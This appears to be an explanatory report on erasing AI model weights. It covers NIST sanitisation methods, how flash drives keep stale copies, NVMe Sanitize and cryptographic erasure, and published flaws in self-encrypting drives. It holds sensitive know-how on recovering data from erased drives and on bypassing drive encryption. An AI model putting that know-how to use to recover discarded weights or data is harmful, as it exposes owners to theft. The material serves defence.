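# Erasing AI model weights: how deletion is checked, where copies survive, and how much attacker effort to assume

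## What does it mean to erase model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and they encode what it can do. To run the model, a program loads them into the memory of specialised chips, called accelerators, and uses them to compute an output from each input. Developers guard their weights because a large model is very expensive to train but almost free to copy. They must also sometimes get rid of a copy, for example because a drive has failed or a partner's licence has run out. Erasing weights means making such a copy unrecoverable, but the word "erase" doesn't specify who must be unable to recover it, and much of the subject's difficulty starts with that ambiguity.

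Most of what is known about erasing model weights comes from storage security, which has long dealt with discarded computers and their disks. The usual American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The guide's second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) advises organisations on how to run a programme for erasing and disposing of storage media. The advice also applies to weights because a drive stores them as it stores any other data.

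### The file and its copies

A weight file is little more than a long list of numbers, with a short header that gives their names and arrangement. Its size follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB (10¹² bytes) at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two bytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, which makes the model cheaper to run, reduces the size to 500 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which fits on a memory card. Developers often split the list of parameters into numbered pieces of a few gigabytes each, but this report counts the pieces as one file.

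Suppose a company runs the 1 TB model on servers with eight accelerators each. The master copy is in object storage, a networked service that keeps data as named objects. The service normally spreads each object over several drives so that one drive failure loses no data, and the company can't see which drives those are. When a server starts, it downloads the object to its own local drive, usually a solid-state drive built from flash memory chips, so that it can later restart without waiting for the network. The loading program then reads the file into host memory, the main processor's working memory, and copies the weights to the accelerators. If the weights are split evenly, each accelerator holds 125 GB.

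Every step in this chain copies the weights, and the earlier copy remains until somebody removes it. Host memory may also keep a copy for a while, since operating systems hold recently read files in spare memory. With a hundred such servers, one master copy has become 201: the object, a hundred files on local drives, and a hundred sets spread over 800 accelerators. Host memory may add up to a hundred more. A command to delete the object affects only one of these copies. How a copy can be erased depends on where it is stored. The company can send commands to its own drives but not to the storage provider's, and memory chips lose their contents when the power goes off, though not always immediately.

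### Occasions for erasure

Hardware often creates the need to erase weights. A drive may fail, for example, and the manufacturer that replaces it under warranty may want it back. A failed drive is hard to erase because it may no longer accept an overwrite command, even though its chips still hold the file. Chandramouli and Hibbard, in the public draft released two months before the final text, treat a drive exchanged under warranty as out of the owner's control because it will not come back. A drive sent out for repair still counts as under the owner's control if the contract with the repairer specifically protects the data's confidentiality.

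Drives from retired servers also go to resellers, recyclers or other departments. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* cites a 2026 survey by his employer, Blancco, in which over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still contained data. Blancco sells erasure software, so it has an interest in the results, and the figures cover business data in general rather than model weights specifically.

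When a customer stops renting a machine, the next customer may write to the same drives. If a drive also holds other customers' data, the provider cannot wipe the whole drive, but it can erase the departing customer's part, which Chandramouli and Hibbard call partial sanitisation. They accept this where the alternative is to do nothing. They prefer to sanitise the whole device because sensitive data can spill into other areas of the drive, such as the spare blocks that replace faulty ones, and because the dedicated erase commands that could reach those areas typically work only on a whole device.

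The remaining occasions for erasing weights come from contracts, policy and law. A partner's licence may end, a developer may withdraw a model it no longer wants anyone to run, or a court may order deletion. In these cases the duty applies to the model rather than a particular drive, so whoever owes it must remove the weights wherever they are stored. Retention rules may instead require owners to keep data, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise them to consult records and privacy officers before erasing anything. A developer in litigation could conceivably be required both to delete and to keep the same file.

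### Sanitisation and level of effort

The technical term for making data unrecoverable is sanitisation. Revision 2 defines it as making access to the target data, here the weights, "infeasible for a given level of effort". NIST's glossary entry for *sanitization* lists this definition alongside others from federal documents, including one from the security standard FIPS 200 that describes a process that removes information "such that information recovery is not possible".

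An organisation can hope to show that an attacker with a stated amount of skill, equipment, time and money would fail to recover the weights, but nobody can show that recovery is impossible for every attacker with every future instrument. The claim "we have sanitised the weights" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies the attacker. A drive might be safe from a buyer with free recovery software but not from a laboratory that takes the chips off the board and reads them directly. In the draft of Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard cover about that range, from a person at a keyboard with no special tools or knowledge to an attacker using state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, which they assume are available to a nation state, for example.

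Revision 2 covers every place the 1 TB copy passes through. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, reports in its summary of the final text that storage media now include working memory, flash, hard disks and cloud storage. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise most organisations to concentrate on media that keep their contents without power. That advice suits weights less well than it suits an office full of laptops, because a server that is running the model always has a complete set of weights in its accelerators' memory.

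The new revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* no longer contains instructions for particular devices. According to NIST's announcement, it keeps detailed guidance only for cryptographic erase, a technique that works on encryption keys. For everything else, including which command to send to a given drive, it refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitising storage), to specifications from the National Security Agency, or to a standard that their own organisation has approved.

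### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST sorts sanitisation into three methods, according to the recovery attempt that each should defeat and the state in which it leaves the medium.

NIST's weakest method is *clear*. In the final text, it applies to "all user-addressable storage locations" and protects against simple, non-invasive recovery through the same interface that the user has. The standard example is overwriting a drive with zeros from first address to last. At 2 GB per second, one pass over an 8 TB drive takes a little over an hour. Administrators used to make many passes, as many as 39 according to the draft. According to Connolly, the final text explains that some media do not need multiple passes, and recommends purge or destroy for more assurance. Clear does not cover storage that the user cannot address. Flash drives have extra capacity of this kind (overprovisioning), and part of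 an old weight file may remain there after a complete overwrite.

NIST defined purge in the 2014 revision as a method that makes recovery infeasible with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. According to Connolly, the 2025 revision keeps that test and adds that the medium should remain potentially reusable. The final text, as given in NIST's *CE*, explicitly classes cryptographic erase as a purge technique. If the drive encrypted the weights before storing them, the owner sanitises the key, leaving a terabyte of unreadable ciphertext. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out in the draft that this may be the only option for the copy in object storage, because the customer has no access to the physical drives.

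According to NIST in 2014, Destroy sets the same laboratory test and also leaves the medium permanently unable to store data. Melting the drive is one example. Merely breaking it is not enough, because a bullet hole may leave portions that a laboratory can read, as Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in the draft. Connolly reports that Revision 2 also advises against shredding and pulverising for anything above the lowest security categories, because modern media store data so densely. A one-terabit flash chip holds 125 GB, so a single chip that came out of the shredder intact could hold an eighth of the 1 TB model.

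The July draft called degaussing, which means demagnetising a disk with a strong field, "a potential destruction technique" because it ruins many devices. The final text in September, as Connolly quotes it, holds that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". The correction is right, and I think most engineers would agree, because a drive can stop working while its data survive, and a magnetic field is no use for erasing flash memory.

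"Destroy" has another sense in cryptography. According to the same NIST glossary entry, destroying a key means making all information about its value unrecoverable. An owner can destroy a key in this sense and still have a working drive.

### Deleting, erasing, eliminating, unlearning

People use "erase" for at least four different operations, and a promise about one of them is easily taken for a promise about another.

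Deleting a file removes its entry from the index that the file system uses to locate files. The system marks the space as free, but the bytes may stay until something overwrites them. Deleting a 1 TB file can therefore take a moment, while overwriting it at 2 GB per second takes more than eight minutes. This kind of deletion meets NIST's definition of "clear" in one narrow case. Some phones and office machines offer no way to rewrite their storage, only a factory reset that deletes the pointers to the files. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept such a reset in the draft as long as the user interface doesn't help anyone recover the data. The exception doesn't cover a server's drive, because the drive can be rewritten.

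Erasing a medium means sanitising one drive or one set of memory chips by clearing, purging or destroying it. NIST's guidance treats each medium individually, and BitRaser notes that Revision 2 calls for a certificate for each one.

Eliminating every copy takes more than sanitisation, because somebody must first know where the copies are. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume in the draft that the organisation can already identify where its information is. They place that work outside the scope of the guide, and warn that an organisation that skips it will probably lose control of some media. In the example above, a company that flawlessly purged 200 of its 201 copies would still have the whole model, and so would anyone who found the last copy.

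Machine unlearning, unlike erasure, alters a model to remove the influence of some of its training data, such as one person's records or a body of copyrighted text, while keeping the model working. This produces a new set of weights, and the old set remains on the drive unless somebody sanitises it. Erasing the weights removes the model's abilities along with that copy, but leaves the training data in place. An order to "delete" something from a model may therefore require unlearning, erasure of the earlier weights, or both, and it should specify which.

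### What is unusual about weights

Stolen model weights are harder to neutralize than most other company secrets. An owner can change a leaked password or revoke a leaked access key, and a stolen customer list slowly goes out of date. But a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of a plain weight file, because the file does not depend on the developer's servers. The thief needs only hardware and code to run it, and may well get both from someone other than the developer.

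The size of model weights gives some protection against theft over a network. Sending 1 TB at one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours, long enough for a monitoring system to notice. Size gives no protection if the weights are still on a discarded drive, because network monitoring can't detect data that leaves the building on a drive.

Copying makes this worse, because a developer can keep a secret formula in one safe, but a model in use runs on many machines at once, and each needs the entire file or a large share of it. Fragments probably matter less than they do for personal records. One surviving line of a medical database can harm the patient it names, whereas a surviving 4,096-byte block of the 1 TB model contains only 4,096 of its trillion parameters, and nobody could run a model from those. The smallest amount an attacker could use is somewhere between that block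 and the whole file.

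## Why can an erase command succeed while data survive on the drive?

An erase command passes through four layers before it affects a stored weight. At the top, the file system keeps an index of files and the numbered addresses that hold each one. Below it, the host interface carries commands from the server to the drive using a protocol, usually ATA on older drives and NVMe on newer flash drives. Inside the drive, firmware on a small processor translates each address into a physical location. Only the bottom layer, a magnetic platter or a set of flash chips, holds the weights.

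A success message comes from one of these layers and covers only that layer's work. A successful deletion removes the file's index entry but may leave the data in the medium. Old data may also survive a successful overwrite, because the firmware may have put the new data somewhere else, even though anyone who reads the same addresses gets the new data.

### How a flash drive moves data

On a hard disk, an address normally refers to the same spot on the platter, so new data written there replace the old. Flash can't overwrite data this way. A flash chip stores data in pages of a few kilobytes, grouped into blocks. It can write a single page, but writing only turns 1s into 0s, and restoring the 1s requires erasing the whole block. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) lists chips with 64 to 256 pages per block, so changing one page in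 place could require erasing as many as 255 others.

Drives avoid this with a flash translation layer, firmware that keeps a map from the server's addresses to physical pages. Suppose address 5,000 holds 4,096 one-byte parameters, and the server overwrites it with zeros:

1. The firmware writes the zeros to an empty page in another block.
2. It changes the map so that address 5,000 points to the new page.
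3. It marks the old page as stale. The 4,096 parameters are still in it.
4. Some time later, when empty blocks run short, it copies the useful pages out of the old block and erases the block. This step is known as garbage collection.

Between steps 2 and 4, the server reads zeros at address 5,000, while a person who reads the chip directly finds the parameters. Garbage collection also creates extra copies, because each page it moves leaves a stale original until the erase. Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them. In the translation layer they used as a baseline, the firmware writes each page's address next to its data, which would help an attacker put the pages of a weight file back in order.

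Flash cells also wear out. Most of the two-bit cells that Wei and colleagues list can be erased about 5,000 to 10,000 times, and the one-bit cells 100,000 times. To wear the blocks evenly, the firmware spreads writes across the whole drive, which is called wear levelling. An administrator who overwrites the same address ten times will therefore probably write to ten different places.

When a flash block fails, the firmware copies out what it can still read, assigns a spare block to the affected addresses and stops using the bad one. Ordinary writes no longer reach the bad block, so whatever it held may stay there for the life of the drive. Hard disks also retire bad areas, so even a full overwrite can miss a small amount of data.

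### The 124 GB that an overwrite may miss

Garbage collection and replacement blocks both need spare room, so manufacturers build in more flash than the server can address, which is called overprovisioning. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6% and 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900 GB, but user data may be stored anywhere in the 1,024 GB.

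physical capacity − addressable capacity = 1,024 GB − 900 GB = 124 GB

If the owner overwrites all 900 GB once, the new data occupy 900 GB of flash, and up to 124 GB may still hold old data. That is enough space for 124 billion one-byte parameters or 62 billion two-byte parameters. For the model with 70 billion two-byte parameters, 124 GB would be 89% of its 140 GB file.

The figure is an upper bound, and a real drive would usually keep less. The firmware erases stale blocks to make room for the 900 GB of new data, and it uses part of the spare area for its own tables. Some stale pages will belong to other files or duplicate one another.

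The bound also holds only if the drive stores every byte it receives. Some drives compress data before writing it, and a terabyte of zeros compresses to almost nothing, so overwriting such a drive with zeros could leave far more than 124 GB in place. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend overwriting with random data, though only one of their drives appeared to compress.

### What each command reaches

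Deleting a file doesn't erase its data, but modern operating systems often follow the deletion with TRIM, a command that marks a range of addresses as no longer in use. (The NVMe equivalent is called deallocate.) The firmware can then treat the pages holding that data as stale, and garbage collection may erase them within minutes or much later. The owner can't tell when this happens, and Wei and colleagues found that the version of TRIM they examined had no reliable effect on data security.

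NVMe offers two stronger commands. One of them, Format, applies to a namespace, a part of the drive with its own set of addresses. According to *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?*, a short guide from NVM Express, the consortium that maintains the protocol, Format can either change the drive's encryption key or physically erase the flash. A drive that encrypts all its data may change the key even when asked to erase the flash.

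Sanitize goes further. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, describe its scope as everything that is, was or could be user data, which includes overprovisioned and retired storage. It comes in three forms:

- Block erase resets the flash blocks themselves.
- Overwrite makes the firmware write a fixed pattern over the medium, up to 16 times. Because the firmware does the writing, it can reach places that a server's own overwrite cannot.
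- Cryptographic erase changes the key and leaves the ciphertext, so it depends on what happens to every copy of the key.

If the power is cut during a Sanitize operation, the drive resumes the operation when power returns. According to a comparison by Peter Onufryk, relayed in *NVMe Sanitize*, a page of technical notes on tinyapps.org, Sanitize also clears caches and buffers that Format may not clear.

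| Operation | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| File deletion | Removes the index entry | All of the data |
| TRIM or deallocate | Marks addresses as unused | Data in pages that garbage collection has not yet erased |
| Full overwrite by the server | Replaces the data at every address | Stale pages, spare area, retired blocks |
| NVMe Format with erase | Erases a namespace or changes its key | Possibly caches and buffers; ciphertext if only the key changed |
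| Sanitize, block erase | Erases all blocks meant for user data | Nothing, if the firmware is correct |
| Sanitize, overwrite | Writes a pattern over all such storage | Nothing, if the firmware is correct |
| Sanitize, cryptographic erase | Changes the encryption key | Ciphertext, and any surviving copy of the key |

IEEE 2883, the engineering standard to which NIST now refers readers, separates clear from purge in roughly the same way. A summary by SNIA, a data storage trade association, lists format and deallocate as examples of clear, and block erase, cryptographic erase and overwrite as examples of purge. "Overwrite" under purge must mean the drive's own overwrite command, because a server that writes to every address can only clear the drive.

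Sanitize is an optional part of the NVMe protocol, so a drive may not support it. *NVMe Sanitize* describes learning this after buying a drive advertised as following version 1.3, which introduced the command. In the forum thread *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, a user posted the capability listing of a 2 TB Corsair drive that supports Format but none of the three Sanitize operations. Until recently, Sanitize also worked only on a whole drive, so a cloud provider couldn't use it to erase one customer's data from a shared drive. Version 2.3 of the specification adds Sanitize for a single namespace, according to heise online's *New NVMe specifications for AI, cloud, enterprise and client applications*.

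### What "success" means for Sanitize

In the base specification by NVM Express (2024), all three Sanitize operations run in the background. The drive returns "Successful Completion" once the operation starts, and the erasure may take much longer. The server must read a separate status log to learn whether the operation finished. A script that waits only for the command to return could record a drive as erased while most of the weights are still on it.

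Under the specification, the Sanitize command includes an action called Exit Failure Mode, which releases a drive from the locked state that follows a failed erasure. If no erasure has failed and none is running, the drive reports success and does nothing else. A script that sends this action code instead of an erase code would therefore get a success message while the data remain on the drive.

The other case depends on the mode the server selects when it starts the erasure. In restricted mode, a drive whose erasure fails stays locked until another restricted attempt succeeds. In unrestricted mode, the server can send Exit Failure Mode and resume using the drive, which then looks normal but may still hold old data. Restricted mode is therefore safer for a drive that has held weights.

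Reading a drive after an erase command is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems. A block or cryptographic erase can invalidate the error-correcting codes that the drive uses to check each read, so reads return an error until somebody writes new data. Because manufacturers don't want their drives to look broken, they use workarounds, which Suhler (2023) lists in *Storage Sanitization*. In one of them, the drive returns made-up data without reading the medium, so zeros at every address would not show whether the cells had been erased. In a later talk, *Storage Sanitization*, Suhler (2024) described a new NVMe state that lets the server read the medium after a successful erasure despite such errors. Even then, as Geldman and Hatfield point out, an auditor can examine only the storage accessible through the interface.

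The owner has to rely on the manufacturer. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe dedicated erase commands as more effective than overwriting but dependent on the vendor having built them properly.

### What Wei and colleagues found inside the drives

Wei and colleagues tested whether vendors had implemented erase commands correctly. They filled drives with a recognisable 88-byte "fingerprint" that included a serial number and a checksum. After applying an erasure technique, they dismantled the drive and read the flash chips directly, bypassing the firmware. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and need only moderate technical skill.

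"Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives" reports tests of 12 drives, three of them USB devices, beginning with the ATA erase command that was then standard. Eight drives listed support for it. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so examining its chips could not show whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased reliably and three did not. Two of the three had a bug that often limited the erasure to the first address, but they returned an error. The third returned success with all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

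The four successes are a little less certain than the three failures. Wei and colleagues declined to judge whether overwriting worked on three of those four drives, because they classed them as encrypting. They don't explain why the same doubt didn't apply to the erase command.

Overwriting a whole drive twice removed everything in most of the completed tests, a better result than the design of flash might suggest. However, one drive still held about 1 GB of old data, 1% of the total, after 20 passes. That is enough space for a billion one-byte parameters, which could make up a complete small model but only a fraction of a large one. On another drive, a commercial four-pass tool left a single fingerprint. Some combinations were not tested because one pass of randomly ordered writes took up to 121 hours.

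None of the 13 published overwriting methods the team tested reliably erased single files. The team used 1 GB files, about the size of the pieces into which developers split weights. According to the paper's summary, between 4% and 75% of the files' contents survived on the solid-state drives, though the detailed results include individual runs as low as 0.01%. For the 140 GB file, 4% to 75% would be 5.6 to 105 GB. These shares probably understate what each method left behind, because the team tried several methods on one drive, and a later method could overwrite data that an earlier one had missed.

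Overwriting a drive's free space did no better. Wei and colleagues deleted small files from one drive and then overwrote its free space 100 times, but 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained. An administrator who deletes a model from a working server and then runs a free-space wiper can expect a similar result.

In principle, firmware could fix this by "scrubbing" stale pages. Writing can always turn 1s into 0s, so the firmware could set all of a page's remaining 1s to 0 without erasing the block. This caused no errors on chips with one bit per cell. On chips with two bits per cell, scrubbing one page always corrupted a partner page, so the firmware had to move that page's data first, and many of the chips developed further errors after a few dozen scrubs or fewer. Scrubbing worked worst on the densest chips, and drives have become much denser since 2011, so the method is less attractive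 now.

### How far the 2011 results apply to current drives

The finding about single files depends on how flash works, and drives still write pages, erase blocks and keep spare capacity. Chandramouli and Hibbard warned in 2025 that a user can't reach all previous data on flash by overwriting it. Anyone who overwrites one weight file on a modern flash drive should assume that part of it survives, though the exact percentages apply to the drives of that earlier time.

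The failure rate of the built-in commands applies less well to current drives. Three failures in seven is a small sample from an early generation of drives, and none of the 12 supported the newer block erase command, whose standard was still in draft. NVMe Sanitize did not yet exist. Its specification is much more detailed, and manufacturers have had years to find their bugs, but more detailed firmware also creates more opportunities for mistakes.

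*Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks* (Wei and Swanson, 2012) followed up the study by evaluating storage media from the US Coast Guard, and again stressed the need to verify erasure. Verification has since become harder because many current drives encrypt everything they store. A laboratory that opens one after an erasure finds either blank cells or noise, and the noise could be ciphertext that can no longer be decrypted or ciphertext whose key is still in the drive. An owner can reasonably expect Sanitize to work on a modern drive from a careful manufacturer, but the 2011 results are a good reason to test a few drives of each model and firmware version before relying on it for hundreds.

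### Overwritten data on magnetic disks

People have long argued about whether overwritten data can be recovered from hard disks. The usual starting point is Peter Gutmann's *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), which argued that a sensitive enough instrument could recover earlier data from traces left after overwriting. A write head never follows exactly the same path twice, so a sliver of the old track may remain at the edge of the new one. The strength of a newly written 1 also depends slightly on whether it replaced a 1 or a 0. Gutmann proposed a sequence of 35 overwriting passes to obscure these traces, most of them designed for particular ways of encoding data on the drives of the period. He later added that running all 35 on any one drive made no sense, because no drive used every encoding.

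Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tried the recovery in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008), using a magnetic force microscope, an instrument that maps the magnetisation of a surface. On drives that had seen ordinary use, they could identify a single overwritten bit only slightly more often than by tossing a coin. The odds then shrink with every further bit. Suppose, generously, that an instrument reads each bit correctly 60% of the time. The chance of getting a one-byte parameter entirely right is

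0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7%

compared with 0.4% for a pure guess. A neural network tolerates some noise in its weights, so an attacker would not need every bit. But with 40% of the bits wrong, including the signs, the result would almost certainly be useless as a model.

Both sides can be right about the physics. Gutmann showed that traces of overwritten data could exist, mainly on drives that stored data far less densely than today's, while Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar showed how little such traces yield in practice. Wei and colleagues knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten hard disk. They allowed that somebody might have done it in secret, which is hard to rule out entirely for a nation state. For a file as large as a set of weights, the evidence still favours Wright's conclusion that recovery is impractical.

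This explains why Chandramouli and Hibbard, in NIST's draft, advise against multiple passes, which they say add very little protection. Extra passes are also slow. At 250 MB per second, one pass over an 8 TB hard disk takes about nine hours, and 35 passes take almost 13 days. Most importantly, extra passes overwrite the same addresses as the first, so they can't reach retired sectors that it missed. When Wei and colleagues tested Gutmann's 35-pass method on flash, it left between 0.8% and 4.3% of a file on solid-state drives and almost 72% on a USB drive.

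### Degaussing

A degausser erases a magnetic disk only if its field exceeds the disk's coercivity, the field strength needed to reverse the magnetisation of the disk's surface. Denser disks store each bit in a smaller patch, which heat can flip at random, so manufacturers use materials with higher coercivity. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in the draft that existing degaussers may be too weak for some newer designs. They add that the label on a drive may not be enough to establish its coercivity, so the owner has to ask the manufacturer.

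A degaussing field too weak to erase the data may still ruin the drive, leaving the owner unable to run another erase command or check the result through the interface. *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, a January 2026 presentation (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), still listed as an open question whether degaussing purges a disk or destroys it, four months after NIST published the final text of its guide.

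The strength of a degausser's field hardly matters for flash, because flash cells store bits as trapped electric charge. Wei and colleagues thought that a degausser might still damage flash chips by inducing currents in their metal layers. They put seven chips through a machine that can thoroughly erase modern hard disks, with a rotating field of 14,000 gauss and an alternating field of 8,000 gauss, and all seven kept all their data. Some hard disks also contain a little flash, for example as a cache, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on degaussing alone for these. A company clearing out a data centre should therefore sort its drives by type before degaussing them.

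## When does destroying the encryption key erase the weights?

Destroying an encryption key erases the weights if the key protected every stored byte of them and no copy of the key survives. With this technique, called cryptographic erasure, the operator only has to sanitise a 32-byte (256-bit) key instead of a terabyte of data. A key that short is quick to erase but also easy to copy, and examining the drive won't reveal whether somebody has copied it.

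### Media keys and key encryption keys

A self-encrypting drive has a circuit that uses a media encryption key to encrypt everything written to the drive, including model weights, and decrypt it when it is read. The drive does this even if its owner never sets a password.

A second key, called the key encryption key, encrypts, or "wraps", the media key so that a thief can't use it just by reading it off the drive. The key encryption key may come from a password, a chip or a remote server. Its owner can replace it by rewrapping the media key, without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

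Reading the weights therefore takes two steps. The key encryption key unwraps the media key, and the media key decrypts the weights. The result of an erasure depends on which key the owner destroys and whether anyone holds a copy in escrow (stored elsewhere for recovery).

| What the owner destroys | Can anyone read the weights? | With an escrowed media key | With an escrowed key encryption key |
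|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unwrapped media key, for example by cutting the power | Yes, anyone with the key encryption key | Yes | Yes |
| The media key, including every wrapped copy | No | Yes | No |
| The key encryption key, leaving the wrapped media key | No | Yes | Yes |

An escrowed media key always restores the weights because it decrypts the ciphertext directly. An escrowed key encryption key restores them only if a wrapped media key also survives, but a wrapped key is tiny and could easily remain in a stale flash page or a backup. An owner who can destroy both keys should do so, although Chandramouli and Hibbard accept the destruction of either one in the draft of NIST's guide.

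### NIST's conditions and how each can fail

**Encryption before the first write.** Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erasure if sensitive data reached the drive before encryption was on, or if nobody knows whether it did. If a company copies weights to an unencrypted flash drive and turns on encryption a month later, the software overwrites each address with ciphertext, but stale pages can survive, as they can after any overwrite on flash. On the drive with 124 GB of spare capacity, up to 124 GB of weights could remain readable even after the key is destroyed.

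Self-encrypting drives can also leave some areas unencrypted. The draft includes a sample statement for manufacturers to adapt, which describes a hypothetical drive that doesn't encrypt its start-up area or logs.

Destroying the encryption key erases the weights only if the owner knows where the keys are stored and can sanitise those places. Encryption software often stores its keys in the file system, so deleting a key file from a flash drive may leave the key in a stale page.

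In the draft of Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard give overwriting a key with zeros, ones or random data as examples of how to sanitise it. In the final version, they instead tie key sanitisation to zeroisation as defined in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules. This gives owners and manufacturers a common term for destroying a key, but the method still has to suit the medium. An ordinary overwrite can miss a 32-byte key on flash for the same reason that it can miss a weight file. The draft mentions block erase as one way to sanitise a key on a solid-state drive.

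**No surviving copies.** Suppose an administrator escrows a drive's key on a company server, and a nightly job backs up the server. If the company sanitises both the drive's and the server's copies of the key, the backed-up copy can still decrypt the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that nobody should trust cryptographic erasure after a key has been backed up or escrowed without high confidence in how and where the outside copies were kept.

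A drive may also use several media keys, one for each part of its storage. A script that changes only one key would leave weights stored in another part readable. The draft therefore tells owners to find out whether the available commands change every key.

**Validated modules.** Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and the draft recommends the same for anyone else who relies on this technique. Without validation, an owner may not notice that a drive generates weak keys. For example, if the drive's random number generator supplies only 32 unpredictable bits, a 256-bit key can take only 2³² values, about 4.3 billion. An attacker who tests a million per second can try them all in 72 minutes, and can recognize the right one because it makes the weight file's header readable.

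A buyer can look up a drive's validation documents, such as SanDisk's *Ultrastar® DC SN650 BiCS5 NVMe® TCG Opal SSD, SED* (2026), the security policy for one data-centre drive. Validation applies to particular hardware and firmware versions, so a firmware update can leave a drive running a version that hasn't been validated.

Owners should also ask what a drive does if the location that stores the key is faulty. The hypothetical drive in the draft's sample statement tries to rewrite the location, continues, and reports success if the operation is "otherwise successful". Such a drive could conceivably report success while an old key remains in the faulty location.

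### How long the ciphertext stays safe

Cryptographic erasure leaves the ciphertext in place, so an attacker who gets the drive can copy it and wait. Chandramouli and Hibbard set the level of effort needed to decrypt it at the lesser of two strengths:

effort = min(strength of the key, strength of the algorithm and its mode)

A cipher's mode is the procedure for applying it to many blocks of data. The draft excludes the simplest mode, electronic codebook, which turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, so long runs of zeros in a model would show up as a repeated pattern.

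If the owner destroys only the key encryption key, the erasure is no stronger than the wrapping on the media key. For example, a 256-bit media key wrapped with a 2,048-bit RSA key has only about 112 bits of protection, because that is how cryptographers usually rate the RSA key's strength. A password can be much weaker. One with 40 bits of unpredictability has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a hundred machines each testing 10,000 per second could try them all in about 13 days.

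Quantum computers would weaken ciphers such as AES, which most drives use, without breaking them. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. For a 256-bit key:

√(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps

At a billion steps per second, a very generous assumption for a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm would take about 10²² years to find a 256-bit key. A 128-bit key would need 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 585 years on one such machine. A million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster, but that would still cut 585 years to seven months. Nobody has built anything close to such a machine, but a 256-bit key adds almost no overhead, so an owner of valuable weights should insist on one.

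RSA and similar public-key methods are much more exposed, because a large quantum computer could break them outright. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an attacker could store the ciphertext and an RSA-wrapped media key today, then recover the weights once such a computer exists.

The harm depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A commercial model may be outdated within a few years, but one that helps people attack computer systems could stay dangerous for longer. In either case, a forgotten copy of the key is far more likely to cause failure than a break in AES-256.

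### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

The most detailed public evidence on how manufacturers handle keys is *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), for which Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of drives from three manufacturers. Those manufacturers made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold from 2014 to 2018. The researchers assumed an attacker who has a locked, switched-off drive but doesn't know the password.

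Many of the drives follow Opal, a standard for self-encrypting drives that requires AES with a 128-bit or 256-bit key. Others accept passwords under the older ATA standard. These passwords were meant to control access, not to encrypt data.

| Drive and year of release | What failed |
|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 (2014) and MX200 (2015) | The drive checked the password but did not use it to protect the media key |
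| Crucial MX300 (2016) | A password consisting of zeros gave access to all the media keys |
| Samsung 840 EVO (2013) | The password did not protect the media key in one ATA setting; an old, unprotected key could survive |
| Samsung 850 EVO (2014) and 950 PRO (2015) | The password did not protect the media key in the same ATA setting |
| Samsung T3 portable | The password did not protect the media key |
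| Sandisk X600 (2017) | In every configuration but one, the drive kept what it needed to unlock itself |

On the MX100, Meijer and van Gastel connected a debugging device to the circuit board and altered the password check in the drive's memory so that it accepted any password. They found no weakness in the Opal mode of the Samsung EVO drives, apart from the old keys on the 840 EVO. Many Windows users relied on these drives' encryption without knowing it, because BitLocker, the encryption program built into Windows, switched off its own encryption when a drive had built-in encryption.

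The manufacturers confirmed the flaws. Meijer and van Gastel had notified Crucial and Samsung in early 2018, several months before publication, and Western Digital, which owned Sandisk, in December 2018. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives. Samsung did the same for its portable drives but told owners of EVO drives to use software encryption. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a statement from Seagate that the flaws did not affect its certified drives.

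These tests used locked drives, whose keys still exist, so they don't directly show that an erase command fails. If a drive generates a new media key and really destroys the old one, a broken password check no longer matters. The results do rule out setting a strong password and forgetting it as a way to erase the weights. On an MX100 this would have erased nothing, because the media key never depended on the password.

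The finding on old keys is more relevant to erasure. The 840 EVO keeps its keys in a small block of data in flash. About once in every 20 updates to that block, the firmware wrote the new version to a different place and left the old one behind. Meijer and van Gastel considered the resulting attack mostly theoretical, because about a week of office use overwrote the old version. But a drive that goes to a reseller right after erasure doesn't get that week of use, so the old version may still be on it.

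Suppose the erase command updated the keys in the same way, which they did not test, and a company erased a hundred such drives, each with a full copy of the model. The chance that at least one kept its old key would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

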